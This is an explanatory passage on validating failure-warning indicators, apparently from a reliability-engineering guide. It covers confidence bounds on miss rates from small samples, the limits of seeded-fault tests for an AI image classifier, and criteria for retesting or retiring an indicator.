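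Acting on an indicator's warnings also makes it hard to tell whether the indicator works. Suppose vibration alerts lead staff to replace 20 bearings in a year, and no pump fails. The failure record would be the same whether the indicator had prevented 20 failures or all 20 bearings had been sound.

Dismantling the bearings helps to tell these cases apart. If 14 are damaged, at least six of the alerts were false. The other 14 alerts may also have been false, because a slightly pitted bearing might have run for another two years. An operator can sometimes find out by running such a bearing to failure on a test rig, or in a pump whose failure would harm nobody. For an AI classifier, the hospital can have doctors read a random sample of images without seeing the classifier's answer, so that it can't influence their labels.

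### What ten successes prove

Even when real failures are available, there are usually too few to establish a low miss rate. Suppose an indicator has caught all of the last ten failures. If its true miss rate is m, and the failures are independent, the chance of catching all ten is (1 − m)¹⁰. The highest miss rate still compatible with this record at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

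(1 − m)¹⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

An indicator that misses one failure in four would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. The same calculation works for other numbers of failures.

| Failures, all caught | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A single miss makes a large difference. If the indicator caught nine out of ten, the upper limit rises from 26% to 39%.

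The number of tests needed also depends on the question. Dempsey and Brandon give a minimum of nine for their gear indicator, but that is the minimum for checking whether damaged and undamaged gears give different readings, not how often the indicator misses damage. Even if the indicator detected damage in all nine tests, its miss rate could be as high as 28%. If it detected damage in all 46 planned tests, that upper limit would fall to about 6% overall, or about 23% for any one of the four operating conditions.

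These limits apply only to failures like the ones in the sample. Ten bearings from one faulty batch may count as little more than one independent test. Testing an AI classifier with seeded faults can produce hundreds of results in an afternoon, but 300 detections of altered contrast are almost no evidence of whether the indicator would detect a new disease.

### When to retest or drop an indicator

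Operators should retest an indicator whenever a change could affect the failure mode, the measurement or the response. Examples are a new bearing supplier, a heavier load, a moved sensor, an updated AI model and a longer delivery time for spare parts. A longer delivery time can make a 10-day warning useless even if the machine itself hasn't changed. ONR also advises nuclear inspectors to consider extra inspections after extreme weather or accidental impacts, which can speed up ageing.

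Any missed dangerous failure calls for an investigation, however good the indicator's earlier record. Operators can judge less serious misses against a target detection rate. The CAA expects helicopter systems to detect at least about 70% of the failure modes they are designed to monitor, a figure based on a review from the mid-1990s. An indicator with a true detection rate of 70% would catch four or fewer out of ten failures only about 5% of the time, so a result that low is good grounds for replacing the indicator. It would catch five or fewer about 15% of the time, so after exactly five catches the operator should collect more evidence.

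The operator can judge false alarms the same way. If half of an indicator's alerts are expected to be correct, the chance of eight false alerts in a row is only 1 in 256. After such a run, the operator should check the sensor and the threshold before concluding that the indicator itself is at fault.

An operator can drop an indicator if a redesign has removed the failure mode, if its warnings always come too late for a useful response, or if another indicator catches the same failures earlier and just as reliably. A long period without alerts doesn't justify dropping an indicator, because rare failures produce few alerts even when the indicator works. If another indicator will replace it, the operator should first run the two together and investigate every case in which only one raises an alert.
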